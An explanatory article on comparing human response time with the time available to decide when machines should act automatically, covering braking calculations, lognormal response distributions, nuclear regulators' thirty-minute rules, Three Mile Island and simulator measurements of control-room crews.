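# Human response time and available time as a test for automatic takeover

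## Comparing the time a person needs with the time available

Automatic takeover means that a machine starts an action, or takes one over, without waiting for a person's command. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down, chemical plants close their own valves, and cars brake by themselves. One of the most common reasons engineers and regulators give for such arrangements is that a person could not have responded soon enough.

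That argument compares two quantities. *Time required* is the time from the first sign of a problem until a person has completed the right action. *Time available*, or the time budget, is the time from the same first sign until the last moment when action can still prevent harm. The *margin* is time available minus time required. The *response threshold* is the time available below which a designer or a rule requires automatic action rather than action by a person. Time required varies between people and occasions, and time available depends on physical conditions that nobody knows exactly in advance.

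### The stages of a response

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road ahead of a driver travelling at 60 mph. The driver has to notice the pedestrian, recognise the danger, choose between braking and steering, and then move a foot to the pedal. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for traffic engineers, divides this process into detection, identification, decision and response, and adds the time the vehicle takes to stop or change lanes.

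Control-room analysts use nearly the same scheme. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), a method for estimating how often operators will fail at a task. Its stages are detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action, and it adds coordination where several teams must work together. Understanding means working out from the readings what has gone wrong. The driver does this with a glance, but a reactor crew may face instruments that disagree and have to go back for more information. The crew's action can also include walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing.

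The time needed also includes the time the system takes to respond after the person acts. Visual Expert, a consultancy, gives the example of a driver braking for a pedestrian at 60 mph. The car covers 88 feet per second, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to reach the brake travels 132 feet before braking begins. Stopping takes roughly another 150 feet and 3.4 seconds, so the driver must see the pedestrian from about 280 feet away.

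Different fields count this delay differently. Traffic engineers stop timing the driver when the driver has just begun to brake or steer. The NRC tells analysts to keep timing until the plant has reached the condition that counts as success. If the crew must cool the reactor below a certain temperature, time required includes the cooling, which typically takes much longer than starting it. Either convention works as long as the analyst counts the delay exactly once, by adding it to time required or subtracting it from time available. An analyst who leaves it out of both will overestimate the margin.

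### Working out the time available

For the pedestrian, the calculation is short. Let *D* be the distance at which the pedestrian first becomes visible, *v* the car's speed and *a* its deceleration under full braking. Without braking, the car arrives after *D*/*v* seconds. Traffic researchers call this the time-to-collision, a measure that *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits to Hayward in 1972. But the driver does not have all of it, because stopping uses up a distance of *v*²/2*a*. The time left before braking must start, the time-to-brake, is

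time-to-brake = *D*/*v* − *v*/2*a*

With the consultancy's figures, the second term is about 1.7 seconds at 60 mph. A pedestrian who becomes visible at 400 feet is 4.5 seconds away, which leaves the driver 2.8 seconds to respond. At 200 feet, the pedestrian is 2.3 seconds away and the driver has less than 0.6 seconds. At 30 mph, the same 200 feet leaves 3.7 seconds, over six times as much, because the car takes longer to reach the pedestrian and less time to stop.

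Steering or accelerating can sometimes avoid a collision after it is too late to brake. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, defines a time-to-manoeuvre for each possible action (braking, steering, accelerating hard) as the latest moment at which that action still avoids the collision. The time-to-react is the largest of these values. This is a reasonable deadline for a machine that computes every option, but it is probably too generous for a person, because a startled driver may brake when only steering would help.

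The calculation for a nuclear plant has the same structure. The NRC finds the time available by taking the time from the start of the event until action no longer helps, and subtracting the delay before the system produces a cue and the operators acknowledge it. Engineers usually get the total time from computer simulations of the reactor's heat and coolant, but simple arithmetic is sometimes enough. In an invented example, a tank holds 400 cubic metres of usable water and a pump draws 10 cubic metres a minute, so the tank runs dry after 40 minutes. If the low-level alarm sounds at 150 cubic metres, 25 minutes have passed and the crew has 15 left. If a second identical pump is also running, the crew has 7.5 minutes after the alarm.

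In the tank example, a designer could also give the person more time without automating anything, by setting the alarm to go off earlier. Road designers routinely use early warnings in this way. The National Academies cite the World Road Association's "6 Seconds Rule", under which drivers should get a sign or other advance warning of any critical point they cannot see six seconds ahead.

The right moment to start the clock is less obvious. Unlike an alarm, a car ahead drifting slowly towards the lane marking has no definite onset. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a method for real traffic that starts the clock when evidence first appears that contradicts what the driver expected, and treats the response as a gradual build-up of such evidence. If time required and time available are measured from the same starting point, moving that point changes both equally and leaves the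 margin between them unchanged. However, figures from different studies often use different starting points.

### Two directions of takeover

Control can pass either way between a person and a machine. In automatic emergency braking, the car takes control from a driver who has not reacted. When an automated car meets a situation it cannot handle, the driver has to take control from the car. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies such changes by who starts them and who is in control afterwards. Whoever starts a change is usually ready for it, and in emergency braking the car both starts the change and ends up in control. When the car hands control back, it starts the change, but the driver has to take over and may be looking elsewhere.

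The driving literature mostly reserves the word "takeover" for this return of control to the driver. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the usage to a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. They also found that "take-over time" has two meanings. In the 2013 study, it is how long before reaching its limit the car warns the driver, which is a time available. In a later ISO standard, it is how long the driver takes to intervene, which is part of the time required. A reader who compares numbers across these papers can easily mistake the time a driver was given for the time a driver took.

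*Automatic takeover* still means a machine acting without waiting for a command. *Driver takeover time* is the time a driver needs to resume control from an automated car, and a *takeover request* is the signal telling the driver to do so (UN rules call it a transition demand). The comparison of times applies both when a machine takes control from a person and when it hands control back. If only two seconds are available, that is an argument for letting the car brake and an equally good argument against having an automated car ask its driver to brake.

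### How long people take

The fastest human responses come from laboratory tests. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse. They then subtracted the time each person needed to start a finger movement, measured in a separate tapping test, and estimated that detection alone took about 131 milliseconds. Responses slowed by only 0.55 milliseconds per year of age, or about 22 milliseconds between the ages of 20 and 60.

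Even this simplest measurement depends on the set-up. Averages in the other large studies that Woods and colleagues list range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and equipment delays, which can reach 100 milliseconds, may account for part of the spread. Reaction times also tended to be shorter among people who pressed when they should not have, probably because some of their quick responses were lucky anticipations.

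About a fifth of a second is best read as a minimum. The participants knew that a signal would come within two seconds, had a finger on the button and had only one thing to do. None of this holds outside the laboratory, and surprise is the best-documented difference. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) reports estimates from a much-cited review of driver braking: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when the driver fully expects the event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as a sudden intrusion into the car's path. An unprepared driver may be looking in the wrong place and has to abandon one expectation before forming another. These times vary between studies. Braking trials in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* gave a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected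 object.

Choice adds time because the person must select a response before starting it. Deciding whether to carry out an action that a procedure already specifies takes the least time, choosing among several strategies takes more, and inventing a plan takes the most. Diagnosis can add far more time than choice, because the evidence may arrive slowly and a person who settles on the wrong explanation has to discover the mistake and start again. According to the World Road Association's guidance, unusual or complex situations on the road add four to six seconds to the time drivers ordinarily take to respond to a sudden need to stop. Response times in a control room are more naturally measured in minutes.

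### Why the average is a poor design value

Response times have a firm minimum but no firm maximum, as *Correctness and response time distributions in the MemTrax continuous recognition task* notes of a memory test. Nobody can respond before the signal has travelled through the eye and brain to the hand, but a person can be distracted or confused for almost any length of time. The distribution is therefore right-skewed, with most times clustered near the short end and a long tail of slower ones.

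Marmolejo-Ramos, Cousineau and colleagues (2015) describe the skew as nearly universal, with several competing explanations, in *On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions*. One older theory treats response time as the sum of a highly variable decision time and a time for perception and movement that follows a bell curve. Another holds that the stages overlap and continuously feed into one another, which leads to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The two distributions are almost impossible to tell apart in practice.

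Plant crews show the same pattern. The NRC observes that most finish close to the median time while a few take far longer, for reasons that go beyond differences in training. The agency recommends a lognormal distribution for time required because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried four distributions on recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best.

With varying times on both sides, the useful question is how often the person will be too late:

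P(late) = P(time required > time available)

To calculate the probability that a person finishes too late, the NRC takes each possible value of the time available, finds the chance that the person has not finished by then, and averages these chances, weighted by how likely each value is. As an integral, P(late) = ∫ [1 − *F*(*t*)] *g*(*t*) d*t*, where *F*(*t*) is the share of responses complete by time *t* and *g* is the probability density of the time available.

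An illustration with invented numbers gives a feel for the tail. Let time required follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.4 seconds and a log standard deviation (the spread of the logarithms) of 0.5. The mean is then 2.4 × e^0.125, or 2.72 seconds. A designer who allowed exactly the mean would find 40% of people too late. With 5 seconds available about 7% are late, and with 10 seconds about 0.2%. The calculation also runs backwards, from the failure rate a designer will accept to the time people must have:

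| Accepted share of late responses | Time people must have |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.6 s |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.3 s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.4 s |

All four rows describe the same people, so the response threshold depends on both human performance and how many failures someone decides to tolerate. In this example, that decision changes the threshold by more than ten seconds.

The estimated share of late responses depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail. If the lognormal is replaced with a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, the share of people late at 10 seconds drops from about 1 in 460 to about 1 in 4 million. If the lognormal is kept but its log standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the time needed for only 1 in 10,000 people to be late rises from 15.4 to 22.4 seconds. An experiment with a few dozen participants cannot distinguish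 these cases, because it will include almost nobody from the tail. The spread also varies by task. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for assessing control-room interfaces, estimates the median task time as the 95th percentile divided by 1.585, which implies a log standard deviation of only about 0.28.

Uncertainty about the time available makes late responses more likely. If the 10 seconds is only a median, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the share of late responses rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. The NRC warns that using a single value for time available underestimates the probability of being late. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, extend the warning to time required, which analysts have typically represented by a single mean, maximum or 95th percentile. Any of these can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews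 and conditions.

Being in time is also not the same as being right. The NRC keeps a separate probability for the crew that has long enough and still misreads the situation or operates the wrong control, and combines the two as

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(late))

If the chance of error is 1% and the chance of lateness is 0.2%, the total is about 1.2%. Extra time won't bring it below 1% unless the crew uses that time to catch its mistakes. The chance of lateness is based on people working at a normal pace. Any effect of hurry on their judgement counts toward the chance of error, so a tight deadline can raise the chance of error even when everyone finishes on time.

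### Three ways of setting a threshold

Few designers complete this calculation. The simplest alternative is to use a fixed time set by convention. American highway engineers allow 2.5 seconds for a driver's perception and response, which is meant to cover most drivers under most conditions. The National Academies give the usual range of measured times as roughly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The thirty-minute rule for nuclear reactors is a similar convention with a much longer time. A fixed time is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it leaves the accepted failure rate unstated and can remain in use after the evidence or judgement behind it is out of date.

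A designer can instead measure how long people take to do the task, choose a high percentile of those times and add a margin for whatever the trials left out. This bases the threshold on evidence and makes part of the accepted failure rate explicit, since with a 95th percentile and no margin, one response in twenty would take longer than the threshold. The margin is hard to set because it has to cover surprise, fatigue and bad conditions that volunteers in a simulator may never have faced.

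Comparing expected losses also takes the machine's performance into account. The designer multiplies the chance that the person will be late or wrong by the harm that would follow, does the same for the machine, and gives control to whichever has the smaller expected loss. The machine's expected loss must include the harm from false interventions, in which it acts when nothing is wrong or when the person is already dealing with the problem. Under this test, a slow human response isn't enough to justify automatic takeover, because a machine that acts in time can still act wrongly.

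## Nuclear reactors: no operator action needed for thirty minutes

A reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay for days. WENRA (2021), the association of western European nuclear regulators, expects the fast shutdown system to work within four to six seconds. That is too little time for a crew to diagnose anything, so stopping the reaction should be automatic. Cooling the fuel afterwards takes pumps, valves and water, which trained operators could run by hand. Under the thirty-minute rule, the plant must not depend on them for the first half hour.

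### Three versions of the rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically in any fast-acting fault, typically one that develops in less than 30 minutes. Nobody should need to intervene for about 30 minutes after that.

Under WENRA's version of the rule, operator action must not be necessary within 30 minutes of the initiating event, the failure that begins the sequence. Safety functions must work automatically or passively, for example by water draining from a tank under gravity. If a design requires earlier action, the organisation that runs the plant must justify it, write clear procedures for it and have crews practise it regularly on a full control-room simulator.

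The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with operator response time in safety analysis, the calculations that show a plant can survive a given accident. A conservative analysis should assume that operators do not diagnose the fault and start to act until a specified time has passed. The IAEA suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant, but it offers these figures as examples and expects each designer to justify the timing for the particular reactor. ONR describes the IAEA guidance as a minimum of 30 minutes, which is firmer than the IAEA's own wording.

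All three apply to design basis accidents, the faults that a plant must be able to withstand. A designer can comply by automating a pump or by providing enough stored cooling water.

### ONR's timeline

ONR divides an event into a series of points in time. In a hypothetical example, a pipe carrying cooling water breaks. A reserve tank automatically starts draining into the reactor, and the crew must start a backup pump before the tank runs low.

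| Point | Meaning | Minutes after the break |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a safety system | 0 |
| T1 | An alarm tells the crew | 2 |
| Tp | The crew has diagnosed the fault and is ready to act | 14 |
| T2 | The analyst may start counting on manual action | 32 |
| Tc | The crew has opened the valves and started the pump | 37 |
| T3 | Last moment at which starting the pump still works | 50 |
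| T4 | The plant is in a safe, stable state | 170 |

From T0 to T1, the instruments must detect the break and raise the alarm. From T1 to Tp, the crew works out what has happened and plans a response. ONR wants a cautious estimate of this interval that allows time for people to finish what they were doing and make sense of a burst of alarms.

T2 comes 30 minutes after the alarm, or at Tp if the crew needs longer than that to get ready. The crew carries out the action between T2 and Tc, and the design passes only if Tc comes before T3. The interval from T3 to T4 is the time the plant needs to respond, so ONR accounts for that delay by setting an earlier deadline, whereas the NRC adds it to the time required.

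In this example, the time available is 48 minutes, from T1 to T3. The crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose and 5 to act, which leaves a margin of 31 minutes. In the analysis, however, the crew is assumed to wait until minute 32 before acting. That splits the margin into 18 minutes before the action and 13 after it.

Suppose the tank is smaller and T3 falls at minute 35. A real crew would probably finish at minute 19, with 16 minutes to spare. The design still fails, because the analyst cannot count the pump as running until minute 37. The designer can either start the pump automatically or fit a bigger tank.

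The thirty minutes offer much less protection when the fault is hard to diagnose. If the crew in the original example needed 40 minutes to get ready, Tp and T2 would both fall at minute 42, and the pump would start at minute 47. A further delay of just over three minutes would make the pump start too late. ONR considers it good practice to check for such "cliff edge" effects, where a small delay makes the outcome abruptly worse.

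### When the thirty minutes begins

WENRA counts the thirty minutes from the initiating event. ONR's underlying principle counts from the start of the safety system, but in its guide ONR tells analysts to count from when the crew learns that the system is needed. In the broken-pipe example, the two regulators' starting points are only two minutes apart, and ONR notes that the event and the alarm often happen at about the same time.

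In a slow leak, the alarm can sound long after the leak begins. Suppose it sounds 20 minutes after. A plant that needs no operator action until 30 minutes after the leak begins satisfies WENRA's thirty minutes, although its crew has only ten minutes' warning. ONR's method would require the plant to cope without operator action until minute 50, thirty minutes after the alarm. WENRA adds that staff must have enough time to understand the situation, so a regulator could still object to the ten minutes.

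The starting point of a fixed allowance matters, because the plant must cope without operator action for longer if the 30 minutes are counted from the alarm rather than from the leak. In comments on an industry paper that listed actions due within 15 or 30 minutes, staff at the American regulator, the NRC (2008), repeatedly asked what the minutes were counted from.

### Why thirty minutes

ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The result of such an analysis would vary with the event, the plant's design, and how well the plant supported the crew.

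The thirty-minute rule exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they have a clear picture of the plant. The risk of error falls as they gain time to think. ONR wants designers to install automatic systems with enough capacity to keep the plant safe during this period.

This argument is based on the risk of error, not on how slowly people act. The rule applies even when a crew may be able to find and start the right pump in ten minutes, because the crew might start the wrong one or shut down something that is working. That is a reason to wait, but it doesn't justify choosing 30 minutes over 20 or 45.

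ONR also warns that time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one. Training, procedures, control layout and task difficulty also matter.

### What operators may do in the meantime

Operators may act during the first thirty minutes. ONR allows them to start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and to intervene when a system has failed to work properly. They may also act for commercial reasons, provided that they cannot undo a correct safety action. The design must prevent them from switching off or weakening a working safety system while the protection signal still requires it. WENRA similarly wants designs that make it unlikely for operators to defeat the protection system but do not stop them from taking correct action in an accident.

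The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, while a light on the control panel led the crew to believe the valve had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water into the reactor, which was losing water through the stuck valve. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls pressure in the cooling system, and concluded that the system was becoming too full. Before five minutes had passed, they sharply cut the flow from the pumps. The top of the core later emerged from the water, and about half the core melted.

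Backup pumps for the steam generators had also started automatically, but closed valves blocked their water. An operator discovered this after about eight minutes and opened the valves. ONR's principles would allow that action, since it restored a system that was not working. They would rule out cutting the emergency injection, because reactor pressure was still low and the injection pumps were working as needed.

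Three Mile Island also shows the limits of extra time. The crew did not isolate the stuck valve until more than two hours into the accident. A plant that needed no help for 30 minutes would have had enough water in the core at the end of that period, but the operators might still have misunderstood what was wrong. They needed better evidence about the valve as well as more time.

Stopping the injection is sometimes the right action. The industry paper that the NRC reviewed describes an event in which the emergency injection starts by mistake while the reactor is running normally. The pressuriser can then fill until water reaches the safety valves, and a valve may stick open and cause a leak. Operators have to stop the injection or make another relief valve available, within a few minutes at some plants. A lock that keeps the pumps running while a signal lasts would also keep them running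 when the signal is false. ONR's ban covers only correct safety actions, so the crew still has to tell a correct action from a false one during the period when error is most likely.

### Exceptions

ONR expects a new design to meet the thirty-minute rule as far as is reasonably practicable, and judges existing plants case by case. The operator of an older plant that relies on early human action must show that automation is not reasonably practicable and that the crew has enough time to act, with a margin for uncertainty. The alarm should be unmistakable, the action should be simple, and the crew should be able to see whether it has worked.

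ONR does not apply the thirty-minute rule to probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are and therefore uses realistic response times. It also exempts actions taken to limit a severe accident (one beyond what the plant was built to withstand), when waiting half an hour would make little sense. But operators know such accidents only from exercises and limited simulator sessions, so ONR treats with considerable caution any claim that they will respond quickly.

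ONR has no equivalent of the IAEA's 60-minute figure for work out in the plant. When the control room directs the work, the analyst allows at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, then adds the time to pass on the instruction, travel and act. If the instruction takes 5 minutes, the walk 15 and turning a stiff valve another 15, the total is at least 65 minutes, so 60 would be too short.

Some jobs need far less than thirty minutes. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might get credit for reacting to an alarm sooner. The driver is already controlling the load, the few possible faults are obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. Almost all of the thirty minutes is for working out what is happening, and the driver has very little to work out. ONR may also accept a shorter time for evacuating a chemical facility on a nuclear site, if analysis supports it.

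### American standards: a different time for each event

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) took a more detailed approach in its standard 58.8, first published in 1984 as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. The standard gave designers tests for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or a machine had to. It also helped them judge when a change to the plant would remove the need for automation.

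The society then reviewed the tests against newer industry data. The conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* reported that the NRC hoped to use the result to settle its position on operator actions. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set minimum times that a design must allow before an analyst can credit the operator. The society did not mean these times as predictions of how long crews would take.

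Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, applied the 1994 times to Korean reactors. The standard sorts events by how often they are likely to happen and allows more time for rarer ones. It adds a period for diagnosis to a period for action, which grows by one minute for each separate manipulation, such as opening a valve. With *n* as the number of manipulations, the times are:

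| Type of event | Expected frequency per reactor per year | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | At least 1 in 10 | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Infrequent | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Limiting fault | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

These figures come from simulator measurements of crews, taken at the 95% level. The total for a limiting fault reaches 30 minutes once the action involves five manipulations, so the American and European times are close for rare, complicated accidents but far apart for common, simple ones.

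Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean nuclear plant designer KEPCO E&C, argue that a uniform 30 minutes is too conservative. In the calculations, assuming that operators wait longer means that more coolant escapes and the accident looks worse. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Korean analysts classed the break as moderately frequent and assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes. For the American design on which the Korean plants were based, the break was classed as infrequent, and the NRC accepted action after 10 minutes. The 1994 standard gives 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how the break is classed.

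The same kind of break thus has four different response times, from 7 minutes to 30. Some of the difference comes from judgements about how often pipes break, which have little to do with how fast a crew can close a valve. Lee and colleagues count their totals from the start of the event, although the standard's diagnosis period begins at the alarm, so their totals are valid only if the alarm sounds almost immediately. They say that Korean plants would need further checks before adopting the shorter times.

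American licences already depend on some quick human responses. The 2008 industry paper lists approved cases in which operators must shut off the main coolant pumps, start emergency feedwater or trip the reactor by hand in less than 15 minutes. It also proposed counting diagnosis as a single one-minute step in some failures of digital control systems, if distinct alarms sent the crew straight to a procedure. The NRC's staff called instantaneous diagnosis unrealistic, because such a failure would set off a cascade of alarms.

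In the NRC's guidance for reviewers, the 30-minute figure refers to the margin between the time available and the time required. When that margin is less than about 30 minutes, the NRC expects the applicant to check the estimate by at least two methods. If the applicant cannot show that manual action will succeed, it should consider automation.

The current edition of the standard is ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reaffirmed in October 2024. It covers how a plant identifies its time-limited manual actions, calculates and validates their times, and keeps track of them. Earlier editions were mainly for designers deciding whether to assign an action to a person or a machine. This one also suits a plant that has already decided and must show that its crews can still meet the time limits.

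### The NRC's calculation of whether to automate more

The NRC considered setting a general time criterion of its own. In 1978 it listed the lack of one as an open safety issue, and it later merged that issue with a related question, NRC's *Issue 27*, about manual and automatic actions. At some plants, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new water source by hand after a pipe break, before the first tank ran out. A criterion would probably have forced owners to automate some of these tasks.

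NRC's *Item B-17* records how the staff estimated the benefit in 1982. They assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. On these assumptions, automatic controls would fail one-hundredth as often as operators early in an accident and one-tenth as often later.

The staff measured harm in person-rem, the radiation dose summed over everyone exposed. They estimated the risk from all American plants over their remaining lives at 280,000 person-rem and attributed 40% of it, or 112,000, to operator error. Half of that fell in the early period and half in the later one.

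They assumed that operators performed 10% of early actions and that a new rule would automate half of these. Automation would remove 99% of the risk from each automated action, since the failure rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. For the later period, they assumed that operators performed 50% of actions, that the rule would automate a fifth of these, and that automation would remove 90% of the risk. The NRC's published results follow from multiplying these figures together:

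- Early: 56,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 2,800 person-rem
- Later: 56,000 × 0.50 × 0.2 × 0.90 ≈ 5,000 person-rem

The total benefit was 7,800 person-rem avoided, or roughly 50 per reactor. The staff estimated the cost at $72 million: $14.3 million for design work at 143 plants, $53.7 million for equipment and installation, and $4 million for the NRC. Each person-rem avoided would cost about $9,200. The staff gave the issue medium priority.

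This arithmetic appears to count the operators' share twice, because the 112,000 person-rem is already their share of the risk and is then multiplied by the fraction of actions they perform. Without the factors of 0.10 and 0.50, the benefit is about 38,000 person-rem, nearly five times as large, and the cost falls to about $1,900 per person-rem. The published figures could still be right if most of the operator error in the 40% had nothing to do with emergency actions, but the NRC doesn't say so. The staff warned that a better analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

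The calculation includes the chance that an automatic control fails when the plant needs it, but it also omits the harm from a control that acts when it should not. Adding that harm would make automation less attractive. Since errors are possible in both directions, the $9,200 figure is a weak basis for deciding either way.

The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, based not on this estimate but on its conclusion that other changes had dealt with the concern. Operators had better training by then, including simulators that matched their own plants. Their emergency procedures started from symptoms such as falling pressure, so a crew could respond without first identifying the fault. Every operating plant had also completed a study of its own accident risks. The NRC relied largely on improving how operators responded, while the European regulators had asked for more time before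 operators had to act.

### Rules and designs in 2025 and 2026

The thirty-minute rule is still spreading. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, included it in a draft guideline, *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), in August 2025. The draft uses WENRA's wording and starting point but covers all nuclear installations, not just reactors. Applicants may use another approach if they can show it is equally safe. ANVS adopted the final guideline that December and published the accompanying policy rule, *Beleidsregel VOBK* (2026), in March 2026.

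Some reactor designers have allowed operators much more than half an hour. Westinghouse designed its AP1000, which entered commercial operation in China in 2018, to keep the core cool for 72 hours after a design basis accident without operator action. It relies largely on gravity, natural circulation and stored water, so the longer period does not depend on a longer chain of automatic commands.

American rules now have a category for plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on any human action during an accident, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Owners can staff these "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" with operators who hold a general licence, instead of the individually licensed operators that other plants must have. The category is part of Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC finalised in March 2026, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part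 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

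## Control-room crews: measured response times and the margins added to them

When engineers began drafting the American standard on operator response times, they had few measurements of how quickly control-room crews respond to a fault. The NRC paid Oak Ridge National Laboratory to collect some. From 1980, the laboratory's contractor, General Physics, recorded licensed crews dealing with faults in training simulators, which are computer-driven copies of a control room. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) covers 34 crews from pressurised-water reactors, who faced 21 sequences of events between them, and 24 crews from boiling-water reactors, who faced ten.

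### Ten faults in a simulator

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, reported on the 24 boiling-water crews, who came from three electricity companies and were on a refresher course. Each crew had four or five people, and nobody told them which fault was coming. Timing started at the first sign of trouble, usually an alarm, and stopped when anyone in the crew took a significant corrective action. The measured time leaves out the rest of the crew's work, so it is shorter than the time required.

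| Fault | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) | Slowest crew (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel damage | 7 | 22 | 24 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 7 | 56 | 60 |
| Feedwater pump trip | 10 | 54 | 78 |
| Feedwater control failure* | 12 | 69 | 88 |
| Loss of off-site power | 12 | 54 | 32 |
| Turbine trip | 17 | 54 | 64 |
| Condenser tube leak | 75 | 321 | 299 |
| Relief valve fails open | 89 | 349 | 262 |
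| Radioactivity in cooling water | 112 | 297 | 285 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum* | 185 | 386 | 385 |

*Timed from the start of the fault instead of the alarm.

The percentiles come from a lognormal curve fitted to each set of times, so they can exceed the slowest time recorded. The 54 seconds for loss of off-site power is probably a copying error, because the upper percentiles for that fault are identical to those for the feedwater pump trip. A curve fitted to the recorded times gives about 40 seconds.

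Most of the quick responses followed an unmistakable alarm that called for a simple, practised action. The slower responses followed faults that took some investigation. After a condenser leak, the crew had to check several instruments to find which of four condensers was leaking. After the relief valve alarm, someone had to leave the main controls and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. Loss of vacuum first showed up as a slow fall in the generator's output, on a digital meter that flickered slightly as the figures changed.

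The seriousness of the fault made no visible difference to response times. The draft standard allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes before the first action, depending on how serious the fault was, and the 1994 edition later allowed the same times for diagnosis. The draft allowed 20 minutes for fuel damage, the only fault in the most serious class, but 95% of crews could be expected to act within 22 seconds. It allowed five minutes for loss of vacuum, which was in the mildest class, but the 95th percentile was nearly six and a half minutes, although timing for that fault started before any alarm. Beare and colleagues called the allowances arbitrary and pointed out that operators' familiarity with an accident depends more on their training than on how often it happens. But the standard also gave serious events more time because they are frightening, and a simulator exercise could not test that reason.

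Even a quick response could come too late. When the feedwater control failed, water in the reactor vessel rose towards the level at which the reactor shuts down automatically. One crew switched to manual control within four seconds and held the level. Eight of the 23 crews with recorded times failed to do so before the shutdown. For at least one of these eight, the first recorded action was part of the response to the shutdown, so the measured time was not the time the crew would have needed to prevent the shutdown.

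A crew's speed on one fault was a poor predictor of its speed on the next. Most of the variation came from the occasion rather than the crew, so retraining a few slow crews would not have removed most of it. Krois and Haas found no consistent effect of experience across the experiments. They put the rate of omitted actions at about 5% and found no apparent link between a crew's errors and its speed.

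### Time-reliability curves

Analysts turn measurements like these into a time-reliability curve, which shows the chance that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. The curve starts at 100% and falls towards zero. If response times are lognormal with median *m* and log standard deviation σ, the chance that a crew has not responded by time *t* is

P(no response by *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/σ)

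where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For the condenser leak, *m* is 75 seconds and σ is about 0.89. The curve then gives a 60% chance that a crew has not acted after one minute, 6% after five minutes and 1% after ten. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, since the slowest of the 21 crews with recorded times took just under five minutes.

Time enters this formula only as *t*/*m*, the elapsed time divided by the median response time. If σ were the same for every task, one curve would apply to all of them. An analyst could then estimate the median for a new task from a few trials, or by asking operators, and read the chance of a late response from that curve.

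The human cognitive reliability (HCR) model, developed in the 1980s, used three such curves. One was for skilled actions that operators perform almost automatically, one for following a known procedure, and one for reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. Each had the form

P(no response by *t*) = exp{−[(*t*/*m* − *B*)/*A*]^*C*}

with its own values of *A*, *B* and *C*. All three curves give 50% at the median, as they must, but they separate quickly after it. At three times the median, the chance of no response is about 0.03% for a skilled action, 3% for a procedure and 8% for an unfamiliar problem.

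*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) tested the model against timings from a full-scale nuclear simulator. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to which of three types of behaviour the analyst chose. This is a serious weakness because the same task can involve all three. For example, a crew may recognise an alarm at once, follow a procedure, and then find that the procedure does not fit.

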